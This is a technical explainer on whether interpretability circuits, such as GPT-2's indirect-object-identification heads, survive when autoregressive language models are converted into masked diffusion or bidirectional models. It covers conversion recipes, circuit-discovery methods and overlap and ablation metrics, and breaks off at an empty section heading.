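# Which internal circuits survive when autoregressive language models are converted into diffusion or bidirectional models

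## Background: next-word predictors, mask-filling models and circuits

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning that they learn to predict each word from the words before it and write from left to right. Masked diffusion models instead learn to fill in words hidden at random anywhere in a text, using the visible words on either side. In the last few years, several research groups have converted autoregressive models into masked diffusion models. They take the trained weights of an autoregressive model, remove the restriction to earlier words, and continue training on the new task. A related kind of further training turns an autoregressive model into a bidirectional encoder, which outputs a representation of a text rather than more text.

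Interpretability researchers have spent years working out what the different parts of autoregressive models do. That knowledge applies to a converted model to the extent that the model still uses the original circuits.

### The parts of a transformer

Autoregressive models and masked diffusion models are both transformers with nearly the same parts. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each token's position, the network keeps a long vector of numbers called the hidden state. Each layer in turn reads the hidden state and adds to it. Interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream.

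Attention heads and MLPs (also called feed-forward blocks) both add to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from the hidden state at each position. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at other positions, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. The average is multiplied by one more matrix and added to the residual stream at the query's position. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head reads from, while values determine what information it moves. An MLP works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. After the last layer, an output matrix (the "unembedding") converts the final hidden state into one score, or logit, per vocabulary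 item. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities.

An autoregressive model also has a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The mask is needed because the model is trained to predict the next token at every position at once. Without it, the hidden state at the fourth token could copy the fifth token from the input instead of learning to predict it. Because of the mask, the hidden state at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so the first word of a sentence has the same internal representation whatever follows it.

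### Two training objectives

For a text of $L$ tokens, an autoregressive model minimises the next-token loss:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1})$$

Here $x^i$ is the token at position $i$ and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The sum equals the negative log-probability of the whole text, because the probability of a sequence is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

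The masked diffusion loss takes more setting up. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, give it in its plain form. For each training text, draw a number $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1. Replace each token, independently and with probability $t$, by a special mask symbol. Ask the network to predict every masked token from the damaged text $x_t$, score only the masked positions, and divide by $t$:

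$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}\log p_\theta(x^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

The factor $1/t$ gives lightly and heavily masked texts the same total weight in training. Without it, heavily masked texts would dominate, since a text of 1,000 tokens has about 100 blanks when $t$ is 0.1 and about 900 when $t$ is 0.9. This weighting also makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the text. Older mask-filling models such as Google's BERT hide a fixed share of the tokens. Nie and colleagues regard the variable share, and the bound that comes with it, as what makes a mask-filler a proper generative model. Because a next-word predictor's loss is exact and a mask-filler's is only a bound, a converted model's loss cannot be compared directly with the original's to measure how much the conversion degraded the model.

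A masked diffusion model needs no causal mask. The tokens it must predict are already hidden in the input, so the network can use the rest of the sequence, both before and after them.

To generate text, the model runs the masking process backwards. Take the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave", followed by four blanks, and suppose that the model has two steps in which to fill them. (The predictions here are invented for illustration.) In the first step the network predicts all four tokens at once: "a", "book", "to", "Mary". It gives high probability to "a" and "to" and much less to the others. The sampling procedure keeps the two confident predictions and masks the rest again, which leaves:

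John gave a \_\_\_ to \_\_\_

In the second step, the network predicts the two remaining blanks, now that "a" and "to" are filled in, and might produce "toy" and "Mary". In general, a step from masking level $t$ down to level $s$ masks a fraction $s/t$ of the new predictions again, so a step from 1 to one half discards half of them. In theory, the discarded predictions should be chosen at random, but Nie and colleagues found that discarding the least confident ones works well in practice. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models*, a survey by Yu, Li and Wang (2025), explains that a token that survives a step stays fixed from then on. More steps take more computation and usually give better text.

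A bidirectional encoder also lacks the causal mask, but people use it to turn passages into vectors. A search system can compare a query's vector with those of a million documents, and a classifier can predict a passage's topic or sentiment from its vector. The causal mask hinders this work because it keeps information about the later part of a passage out of the representations of the earlier part.

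### A circuit: indirect object identification

Most interpretability work on autoregressive models looks for circuits. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge connects one node to a later one if the first node's output is part of the second's input. A circuit for a task is a small subgraph that reproduces the whole model's behaviour on that task. They call a circuit faithful if corrupting every edge outside it leaves that behaviour roughly unchanged.

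The standard example is indirect object identification. The prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" should continue with "Mary", so the network has to pick the name that is not already the giver. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences. The model scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. They then traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads, working backwards from the output.

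At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "John" and write a flag into the residual stream, recording that the name has occurred before and where. *Induction heads* add the same information indirectly. A *previous token head* first copies "John" into the hidden state of the following word, "and", and an induction head at the second "John" then attends to that copy.

The rest happens at the final word, "to". *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) attend from "to" back to the second "John" and copy the flag to the position of "to", where the next group of heads forms its queries. These *name mover heads* attend from "to" to the names in the sentence and copy whatever they attend to into the output. The flag steers them away from "John", so most of their attention (0.59 on average) falls on "Mary". Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately by feeding names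 directly to the heads. The name was among the top five candidates in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

*Negative name mover heads* make the model less likely to choose the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that they soften the penalty when the model is wrong. The researchers discovered *backup name mover heads* by accident. When they switched off all the name movers at once, the correct name's lead fell by only 5%, because these other heads took over the copying. A head that appears to have a new role in a converted model may therefore have been able to perform it before conversion.

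GPT-2 small keeps 87% of its lead with everything outside the circuit switched off, which is good but well short of a complete account. A search for counterexamples found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 logits. Wang and colleagues also left out the MLPs, which contribute to the task. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later MLPs destroyed the ability.

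Every attention link in this circuit runs from a token to an earlier one, as the causal mask requires. The circuit detects the repetition at the second "John" because the first "John" cannot attend to the second. A model without a causal mask could detect it at either position.

### How researchers find circuits

The simplest tool is ablation, which means switching a component off and checking whether the behaviour suffers. One way to do this is to set the component's output to zero, but later components may depend on that output having its usual average size, so zeroing it can break things unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found zeroing noisy, so they replaced the output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a head outputs a name but removes which name it is.

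Activation patching is more selective. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe it in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, save the internal activations from one run, and paste some of them into the other. For the store sentence, the second prompt might change the second "John" to "Sally", so that no name repeats and the model has little reason to prefer "Mary" to "John". Pasting a head's output from the "Sally" run into the original run tests whether the head is *necessary*. If it is, the lead of "Mary" shrinks. Pasting in the other direction tests whether the head is *sufficient* to bring the lead back. Causal tracing, the usual method for studying how models recall facts, tests sufficiency. The two tests can disagree when either of two heads can produce the lead alone. Restoring one head then brings back the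 full lead, but removing one has no effect, so a researcher who ran only the necessity test would conclude that neither head matters.

Patching is slow when the object of interest is the edge. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, each edge needs its own run, and a model with 7 billion parameters has far more. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed an estimate that covers all edges in two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

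$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and the altered prompt, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient, the rate at which the loss responds to small changes in the input of $v$. In words: how far would the signal move, times how sensitive the result is to such a move. The method is edge attribution patching. On average it recovered known circuits better than the earlier automatic methods, which is somewhat surprising, because its individual scores were poor estimates. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relation between the estimated effects and the effects that real patching produced ($R^2 = 0.27$).

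One cause of error is a gradient that is flat at the original prompt, which makes the estimated sensitivity near zero even for an important edge. Hanna and colleagues corrected for this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, ranging from one prompt to the other; five blends were enough. Their method, EAP-IG (the "IG" stands for "integrated gradients"), found circuits at least as faithful as those from the original method. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) used EAP-IG in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the most direct comparison of circuits before and after conversion. Their circuits are therefore estimates from gradients, which they checked by ablation in some cases. Nobody has analyzed these circuits head by head, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 small.

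The last tool, the logit lens, translates a component's output into words. It applies the model's output matrix to an activation from the middle of the network, as if it were the final hidden state, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. For a name mover head, these should be names. Kong and colleagues apply the lens to single heads and MLPs, but caution that a high score for "Mary" means that the output points in the direction of that word and doesn't prove that the component predicts it. Later layers may use the same activation for another purpose.

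### The models

Direct evidence on what survives conversion comes from a handful of pairs, each consisting of an autoregressive model and the diffusion model made from it. Gong, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) produced two of these pairs in *Scaling Diffusion Language Models via Adaptation from Autoregressive Models*, converting GPT-2 into DiffuGPT and Meta's LLaMA-2-7B into DiffuLLaMA-7B. The GPT-2 pair is small but useful, because the GPT-2 family is the one whose circuits researchers have mapped most closely.

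The third pair has the stronger models. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, kept its architecture and trained it as a diffusion model on 580 billion tokens, about 3% of the 18 trillion used to train Qwen2.5. They also replaced the plain $1/t$ weight with one that varies between blanks and is larger for those near visible tokens. Dream-7B therefore differs from DiffuLLaMA-7B in both its starting model and its training recipe, so when the two pairs disagree, it is hard to tell which difference is responsible.

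Comparing a converted model with its autoregressive parent cannot by itself show that a shared structure was inherited, because any network that learns to fill blanks in English might develop that structure, whatever its starting weights. Testing this requires a masked diffusion model trained from scratch, usually LLaDA-8B, which Nie and colleagues trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. The same comparison helps interpret test scores. On Sudoku puzzles, Ye and colleagues report 21.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 81.0 for Dream-7B, which was converted from it. LLaDA-8B scores 46.0 under the same protocol. Since LLaDA-8B outscores Qwen2.5-7B without inheriting its weights, at least part of Dream's advantage probably comes from diffusion training.

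LLaDA-8B is only a rough control because it differs from Dream-7B in its data and tokenizer and has had far less training in total. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), which presents a stronger 8-billion-parameter successor also trained from scratch, reports that the first LLaDA remained behind Qwen2.5. If a structure appears in Qwen2.5-7B and Dream-7B but not in LLaDA-8B, inheritance is the natural explanation, though LLaDA-8B's weaker training could also account for the gap. Despite the shared name, the models in *LLaDA2.0* (2025), which go up to 100 billion parameters, were converted from autoregressive models and so cannot serve as native controls.

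Test scores are weak evidence of how a model computes its answers. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the converted model Dream-7B scores 69.5 and the original, Qwen2.5-7B, scores 71.9, so the converted model can do most of what the original could on such questions. It might use the same heads in the same order, or it might have moved the work to other layers or spread it over many components where a few once sufficed. The answer "Mary" would look the same in every case. Conversion starts training from the original weights, but it may not preserve the original computation.

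## What conversion changes and what it leaves in place

The converted model has the same layers, heads and MLPs as the original, in the same places, so researchers can compare a particular head before and after conversion. Gong and colleagues did not even add the extra input that many text diffusion models use to represent how much of the text is masked, since the network can infer this from the number of masks.

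At least five other things change: which positions can attend to which, what the network has to predict, what its input looks like, what text it trains on, and how many times it runs to produce an answer. If a circuit looks different after conversion, any of these could be the cause.

### Five changes at once

Removing the causal mask changes the model's hidden states even before any further training. In the store sentence, the hidden state at "Mary" depended only on "John and Mary", but now depends on the whole sentence. A head's attention weights must still sum to one, so any weight on later words reduces the weight on earlier ones, and every layer above receives a different input.

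Conversion changes what the network predicts less than it seems to. Gong and colleagues point out that next-word prediction is a special case of diffusion in which the masking always proceeds one token at a time from the right-hand end. Filling in blanks after an intact prompt is therefore close to the original task, unlike filling in blanks scattered through a sentence. The store sentence has its only blank at the end, so a circuit study that uses such prompts may find more survival than it would with blanks in mid-sentence.

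The input now includes a mask symbol, and the original model was never trained with a symbol in that role. For DiffuLLaMA-7B and the smaller DiffuGPT, Gong and colleagues reused an existing vocabulary item as the mask and recommended choosing a rare one, but for the larger DiffuGPT they added a new symbol. Masking also removes words from the context, so if it hides one of the two "John"s, the heads that detect a repeated name can no longer detect the repetition.

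New training text can change a model even if the training task stays the same. As a control, Gong and colleagues trained the medium-sized GPT-2 further on DiffuGPT's corpus, but still as a next-word predictor. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-2 scored 67.4, the control 66.7 and DiffuGPT 59.6, so nearly all of the loss came from the conversion. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage, the scores were 38.3, 36.7 and 37.2 in the same order, so further training alone could account for the small drop. A comparison of circuits needs the same kind of control, because further next-word training might also change a circuit.

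Finally, an autoregressive model computes the hidden states of earlier words once and can store them for reuse. A fully bidirectional diffusion model recomputes every hidden state on every pass, and the state at "Mary" changes as the model fills in the blanks around it. The model may therefore use a different circuit on the next pass from the one found on this pass.

### The output shift

In "The Eiffel Tower is in \_\_\_", with each word treated as one token, the original model uses the hidden state at "in", position 5, to predict the word at position 6. A standard masked diffusion model predicts that word from the hidden state at position 6, where the mask is. A model converted to work this way would have to move the answer it already forms at "in" one position to the right. Gong and colleagues instead kept the original convention, known as the output shift, in which the hidden state at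 position $i-1$ predicts token $i$. Their models therefore still predict "Paris" from the hidden state at "in".

If two words are masked, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in \_\_\_ \_\_\_" with "central Paris" missing, the model still predicts "central" from "in", but it predicts "Paris" from position 6, which holds a mask. The original model would have had "central" at position 6 and based its prediction partly on that word. The converted model has to learn to predict the next word from a position whose own word is missing. This difficulty may go away during generation. If the sampler fixes "central" first, the next pass predicts "Paris" from a position that holds a real word again.

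With the shift, the model predicts each masked token from the position to its left, which is often masked too during training. Each token is masked independently with probability $t$, so the left neighbour of a masked token is also masked with probability $t$. Since all masking levels count equally in the loss, on average half of the training weight falls on predictions made at masked positions. The share is below half for Dream-7B because its loss gives more weight to masked tokens near visible ones. Without the shift, every prediction would be made at a masked position.

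Ye and colleagues adopted the shift for Dream-7B. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) also keeps it, in a later recipe designed to hold the model's internal representations near the original's. The evidence that the shift helps comes from a small experiment by Gong and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-2 small with the diffusion loss on school mathematics problems. The model scored 45.4% with the shift and 33.5% without it, while a network with random starting weights scored 28.0%. Starting from GPT-2's pretrained weights therefore added about 17 points with the shift and under 6 without it. GPT-2 medium fell from 49.7% to 34.5% without the shift. These were short fine-tuning runs on one task, and a longer conversion might make up the difference.

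Kuiper and Bagheri (2026) provide a counterexample in *BYOD*, where they converted four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters without the shift, using at most 102.4 million tokens each. They froze all the original weights and trained only low-rank adapters (small added matrices) on the queries and values of the attention heads. The resulting models can generate text from a fully masked start. The converted Llama 3.1 8B averaged 48.7% on nine benchmarks, compared with 58.8% for the original model and 51.9% for the instruction-tuned LLaDA-8B, a native diffusion model. The converted Qwen2.5-7B fell much further, from 71.6% to 49.0%, with the largest drops in code and mathematics.

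So the shift isn't necessary for a working conversion, but what it would have added is unknown because none of the four models uses it. Their MLPs, keys and output matrix are identical to the parent's, yet the answer now appears one position later, and it is unclear how. Perhaps the old circuit still assembles the prediction at the word before the blank, and a few heads at the blank copy it from there. Applying the logit lens at that earlier word would be an easy first check.

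### Opening the mask: DiffuGPT, DiffuLLaMA-7B and Dream-7B

Gong and colleagues relaxed the causal mask gradually when they converted GPT-2. At each training step they sampled how much of the text to the right the model could attend to, and they raised the amount over 10,000 steps until attention was fully bidirectional. This was a small part of training, which lasted a million steps for the smaller DiffuGPT and 160,000 for the larger one.

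DiffuLLaMA-7B had no such phase. When GPT-2 small was fine-tuned on mathematics problems, skipping the gradual relaxation lowered its score by only about two points, from 45.4% to 43.3%. Gong and colleagues therefore opened the mask at once for the 7-billion-parameter model, which also simplified the code. *LLaDA2.0* attributes gradual relaxation to both DiffuLLaMA and Dream-7B, but Gong and colleagues state that they omitted it at 7B, and Ye and colleagues describe no such stage in training Dream-7B.

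An abrupt switch to full attention disturbs the model. When Ye and colleagues converted the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA3.2 in a trial run over 200 billion tokens, the loss started high, which they attribute to the change from causal to full attention. Throughout the run, however, it stayed below the loss of an identical model trained from scratch. A high learning rate (the size of each weight update) quickly destroyed the left-to-right knowledge in the original weights, while a very low one made it harder for the model to learn diffusion. Two conversions with the same mask, objective and data could therefore keep different amounts of the original knowledge if their learning rates differ.

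### Keeping some left-to-right order

Block diffusion is a compromise between autoregressive and diffusion models. It divides the text into blocks, generates the blocks from left to right, and fills in the blanks within each block in any order. It amounts to next-token prediction when each block is one token long, and to full masked diffusion when one block covers the whole text.

*LLaDA2.0* changes the block size in stages during training. Starting from the autoregressive models Ling-mini-2.0 and Ling-flash-2.0, it raises the block size from 1 to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096 tokens, where a whole training sequence forms a single block. Most of the large-scale training happens at this final size, with full bidirectional attention. The block size is then reduced to about 32, because small blocks make generation faster. The finished model works from left to right between blocks, after a long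 period of training without that order.

Tian, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Next-Token to Next-Block*, stay closer to the original model by keeping the causal mask for the prompt and all finished blocks. Words can attend to later words only within the block under construction, whereas in the usual form of block diffusion they can also do so within finished blocks. After 2,000 training iterations from the same autoregressive model, this arrangement scored 68.8% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and 41.5% on the coding benchmark HumanEval, compared with 60.1% and 24.4% for the usual one. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) reports a similar benefit in a matched comparison, where keeping attention causal within the prompt lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 34.1 to 28.7.

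Tian and colleagues add two more safeguards. They gradually double the block size until it reaches 32, and they keep training the model on next-word prediction in the causal part of the text, at half the weight of the diffusion loss. For openPangu-7B, a Huawei model, the average over four benchmarks was 48.95 with neither safeguard, 52.97 with the next-word loss and 54.94 with both. They object to the gradual relaxation used for DiffuGPT because it shows the model random fragments of future text, which may mislead it. Their results only partly support this objection. Their own version of that method, adapted to blocks, did worse than an abrupt switch on openPangu-7B and Qwen3-8B but slightly better on Qwen3-4B.

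*From AR to Diffusion* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the mildest conversion of the group, which never removes the causal mask. Its model, FLUID, also starts from openPangu-7B. Given a stretch of text followed by up to 16 masks, FLUID predicts several of the missing words in one pass. It predicts each word from the positions to its left, so it cannot use words to the right of a blank. It too trains on a next-word loss alongside the diffusion loss. Ma and colleagues train small adapters on the original network, plus a new component that chooses how many words to attempt at once. They train on responses that openPangu-7B itself generated, so the data also stay close to what the original model would produce.

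The amount of training varies even more than the attention mask:

| Converted model | Starting model | Attention during conversion | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuGPT | GPT-2 | opened over 10,000 steps | over 100 billion |
| DiffuLLaMA-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | fully open from the start | 65 billion |
| Dream-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | fully open | 580 billion |
| BYOD models | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral 8B | fully open from the start | up to 0.1 billion |
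| NBDiff-7B (Tian and colleagues) | openPangu-7B | causal context, open block of 32 | 800 billion |
| FLUID | openPangu-7B | causal throughout | about 2.6 billion |

DiffuGPT's total comes from repeated passes over 30 billion distinct tokens. The figure for NBDiff-7B combines 700 billion tokens of ordinary training with 100 billion on longer texts, and excludes later instruction tuning. The comparisons between safeguards used only about 30 billion. FLUID's figure is the product of 32,000 iterations, 80 sequences per iteration and 1,024 tokens per sequence. The largest training budget is nearly 8,000 times the smallest, so conversion ranges from a light adjustment to what is effectively a second pretraining.

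### What the recipes predict about circuits

One hypothesis is that the output shift protects the last stage of a circuit. In the store sentence, a converted model with the shift must still predict "Mary" at "to", so training should do little to move the work of the name mover heads to another position. Without the shift, the model must predict the answer at the blank instead. The protection would apply only to blanks that follow a visible word, and it wouldn't extend to earlier stages of the circuit, such as detecting that "John" occurs twice.

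A proper test would convert one model twice, with and without the shift, and compare both sets of circuits with the original's. No published study appears to have done this. Kong and colleagues traced circuits in DiffuLLaMA-7B and Dream-7B, but both models keep the shift, so the study can't isolate the shift's effect.

Keeping left-to-right order should protect the earlier stages. Tian and colleagues keep the context causal, so the model still has to detect the repetition at the second "John" or later, as the duplicate token heads already do. The hidden states in the prompt can change only through changes in the weights, whereas in DiffuLLaMA-7B and Dream-7B they also change because each word can attend to later text. FLUID extends this protection to the words being generated.

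The block order in *LLaDA2.0* should protect circuits much less. The store sentence is about 13 tokens and can fit inside one 32-token block, where both "John"s can attend to each other. Circuits that span several blocks would be safer in the finished model, but the long phase of fully bidirectional training could already have altered them.

So far, only behavioural evidence supports this second hypothesis. The benchmark gains from a causal context would be expected if useful left-context circuits had survived, but they could also arise because a smaller change to the attention mask makes the new task easier to learn. The hypothesis remains untested at the level of circuits because Kong and colleagues' two converted models both have fully bidirectional attention.

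The recipes of Tian and colleagues and of Ma and colleagues include a next-word loss, which should also help preserve the circuits that predict next words, because the model must keep doing that task. This too is untested, and the loss rewards the ability rather than any particular set of heads.

Shorter training should also leave more of the original model in place, so DiffuLLaMA-7B, trained on 65 billion tokens, should resemble its parent more than Dream-7B, trained on 580 billion, resembles its own. But the two pairs differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to confirm this. Measuring circuits at several checkpoints of a single conversion would isolate the effect of training length.

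## What it means for a circuit to survive

Comparing a circuit before and after conversion requires a decision about what counts as the same circuit. There are at least five possible standards:

- The same components matter: the task depends on the same heads and MLPs as before.
- The same edges matter: those components also pass their outputs to the same places.
- The computation sits at the same depth, in roughly the same layers.
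- The components read and write the same information, so that a head that copied names still copies names.
- The model carries out the same algorithm, perhaps with other components.

The standards look like a ladder, but meeting one does not guarantee meeting the next.

### Where the standards come apart

The usual score for shared edges is the Jaccard index. If $E_A$ is the set of edges in the autoregressive model's circuit and $E_C$ the set in the converted model's, then

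$$\text{edge overlap}=\frac{|E_A\cap E_C|}{|E_A\cup E_C|}$$

Edge overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number found in either circuit. The same formula applied to heads and MLPs gives component overlap, and the two scores can differ widely. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks within GPT-2 small. In one task the model names a country from its capital ("Tirana, the capital of"), and in another it names a category ("diamonds, and other"). The circuits for these tasks had a component overlap of 0.58, but their edge overlap was not notably higher than that of unrelated tasks. GPT-2 small therefore uses many of the same components for both tasks but connects them differently. Conversion could likewise keep a circuit's components and change the connections between them.

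Kong and colleagues measure depth by a circuit's centre of gravity:

$$\text{centre of gravity}=\frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l}$$

Here $l$ is the layer number and $A_l$ is the total importance of the circuit's components in that layer. A component's importance is the sum of the attribution scores on the circuit edges that enter or leave it. Because the formula weights layers by importance, two circuits with identical edges can have different centres. If a circuit has components only in layers 5 and 25, and layer 25 carries three quarters of the importance, the centre is layer 20. If conversion reverses the proportions, the centre moves to layer 10 although every edge is still there. The centre can also stay the same when importance moves between layers, since a circuit with its importance split evenly between layers 2 and 26 has the same centre as one with all its importance in layer 14.

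Comparing layers between models with different numbers of layers requires relative depth. Kong and colleagues calculate relative depths for Qwen2.5-7B and Dream-7B by dividing by 32, but these models have 28 layers, so the raw layer numbers are safer to use.

A head can also stay in the same layer, remain important and copy something else. In the lists that Kong and colleagues publish for indirect object identification, the first edge for both Qwen2.5-7B and Dream-7B runs from head 24 of layer 24 to the output. Through the logit lens, the head's top candidates are "Gad" and "ogen" in Qwen2.5-7B and "i" and "in" in Dream-7B. These differences don't establish whether the head's function changed, because the lens gives the top candidate a probability of only about 0.001 in the original and 0.000008 in the converted model, which is close to an even spread over the whole vocabulary. The head can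 still matter in both models if it raises "Mary" relative to "John" while putting neither near the top.

Pasting activations from one model into the other is a more direct test. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced this technique, cross-model activation patching, to compare a base model with three fine-tuned versions on entity tracking (following what a text says about each object). The base model's circuit persisted in the fine-tuned models and performed the same function, with help from some extra components. Those models still predicted the next word, so they were an easier case than a converted model. If a converted model could use an activation pasted in from its parent, that would be good evidence that both encode the information in the same way. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the converted model might hold the same information in a different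 numerical form.

A component may do the same thing as before but play a different part in the algorithm. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia, a family of autoregressive models with checkpoints saved throughout training. Copy suppression heads lower the score of a word that appears earlier in the text and that the model is already likely to predict. In GPT-2 small, they lower the score of the right answer, "Mary". In Pythia, both names already have high scores when the signal reaches these heads, so the heads lower the score of the more frequent name, "John", which helps the model answer correctly.

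An algorithm can also survive when the components that implement it change. Tigges and colleagues traced circuits at 154 checkpoints over 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160m, some heads later performed their original roles weakly or not at all, while the overall algorithm for indirect object identification stayed the same. A converted model that shares few heads or edges with its parent may therefore still solve the task with the same algorithm.

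### What an overlap score means

A low overlap between two circuits can still be far above chance. For example, if two hypothetical circuits of 1,000 edges each share 300, they contain 1,700 different edges between them, so their overlap is 300/1,700, or about 0.18. If each circuit were instead drawn at random from a million edges, each edge in the first would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in the second. The two would then share about one edge, and their overlap would be about 0.0005. The overlap of 0.18 is about 350 times higher.

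A million edges is realistic for models of this size. Qwen2.5-7B has about 0.94 million edges and LLaMA-2-7B has about 1.6 million, if they are counted the same way as GPT-2 small's 32,491, with separate query, key and value inputs for every head.

Hanna and colleagues test overlap against chance with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If a model has $N$ edges and the two circuits have $K$ and $n$, the probability that they share exactly $k$ is

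$$\frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Adding this up for $k$ and all larger values gives the probability of sharing at least $k$ edges. In the invented example, the probability of sharing at least ten edges is roughly one in ten million.

Above-chance overlap is weak evidence that a circuit survived, because some edges belong to almost any circuit. The edge from the input to the first MLP, for instance, is often crucial whatever the task. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues often found edge overlaps of 0.05 to 0.15 between different tasks, whereas two random 1,000-edge circuits in that model would have an overlap of about 0.016. A stricter test is whether the converted model's circuit for a task resembles the parent's circuit for the same task more than it resembles the parent's circuits for other tasks. Kong and colleagues traced four tasks in each model, so they have the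 circuits needed for this comparison, but they report overlaps only within each task.

Even when a model hasn't changed, repeated circuit discovery doesn't give a perfect overlap score of 1. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit discovery on 100 random resamples of the same prompts in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Across models and tasks, the circuits from different resamples had an average overlap of 0.561. Changing the method's settings had an even larger effect. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to complete a date with a later year, one reasonable combination of settings produced a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit was 0.086.

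Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8. They report a figure of 0.561, but conversion studies could exceed it, because many of the circuits it is based on were tiny. Those in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had between 3 and 33 edges, so a few borderline edges could change the score a great deal. The result still means that a conversion study should resample its own prompts and report how much each model's circuit overlaps across resamples. Kong and colleagues don't report this overlap.

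Circuits also vary with the wording of the prompt. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits shared almost no edges. Méloux and colleagues report a much milder effect, with an average overlap of 0.799 between circuits from paraphrased prompts, but they did not paraphrase the agreement task. Wu and colleagues also extracted a circuit for each sentence, whereas Méloux and colleagues averaged over many prompts before extracting one, which can hide this kind of split.

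This matters for conversion even when both models receive the same words, because a diffusion model's prompt also contains a mask where the answer belongs, which slightly changes the format. If the original model already had two circuits for the task, conversion might only have changed which one the prompt activates.

The cut-off at 1,000 edges is also somewhat arbitrary, since an edge ranked 1,001st counts for nothing. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids the cut-off by scoring every edge and measuring how well the rankings from two tasks agree. Sun tested this on Gemma-2-2B, using addition problems in which each number had one to eight digits. When a rank correlation of 0.4 counted as equivalent, all 64 combinations of digit lengths belonged to one family, but at 0.6 they split into about five, so the result still depends on a threshold.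 Hanna and colleagues also object to comparing full rankings because most edges hardly matter to the task, so agreement across all of them may have little to do with the circuit.

### What ablation adds

Even a high and stable overlap is weak evidence that two circuits do the same work. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest automatically discovered circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the known circuit for indirect object identification. When they corrupted everything outside it, GPT-2 small retained none of its ability on the task. With the equivalent circuit for completing dates, the model retained 51% of its ability. A single missing edge can cause much of the loss. One circuit for subject–verb agreement overlapped heavily with a reference circuit but performed poorly, probably because it lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP.

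Across pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness are correlated, at 0.83 for edges and 0.86 for components. Much of that correlation comes from pairs whose circuits share almost everything or almost nothing. Between these extremes, overlap predicts little. For example, Hanna and colleagues found that the category circuit achieved a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital-to-country task, while the capital circuit achieved only 0.2 on the category task. (A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well on a task as the task's own circuit.) These two circuits have a component overlap of 0.58, but because overlap is symmetrical, it cannot reflect this difference.

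A researcher could run the same test on a converted model by keeping the parent's circuit edges active, corrupting all the others, and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Kong and colleagues do not report this test. Their 1,000-edge circuits have a faithfulness of about 0.6, below the 0.85 that Hanna and colleagues aim for, so a substantial part of the behaviour depends on edges that the overlap score leaves out. With 800 edges, the circuits no longer connected input to output.

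Ablating the edges that Qwen2.5-7B and Dream-7B share for indirect object identification reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while removing an equal number of randomly chosen unshared edges left it at 92.4%. The modest overlap between the two circuits (0.193) therefore includes edges that the task depends on, which the overlap score alone could not have shown. This control is lenient, however. Shared edges rank among the top 1,000 in both models, so they probably have higher scores than a random selection of the others, and removing them should do more harm regardless of whether they are shared. A stricter control would remove unshared edges with equally high scores. Ablation also does not show what information an edge carries, so an edge could be essential in both models but carry different information in each.

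### Inheritance and convergence

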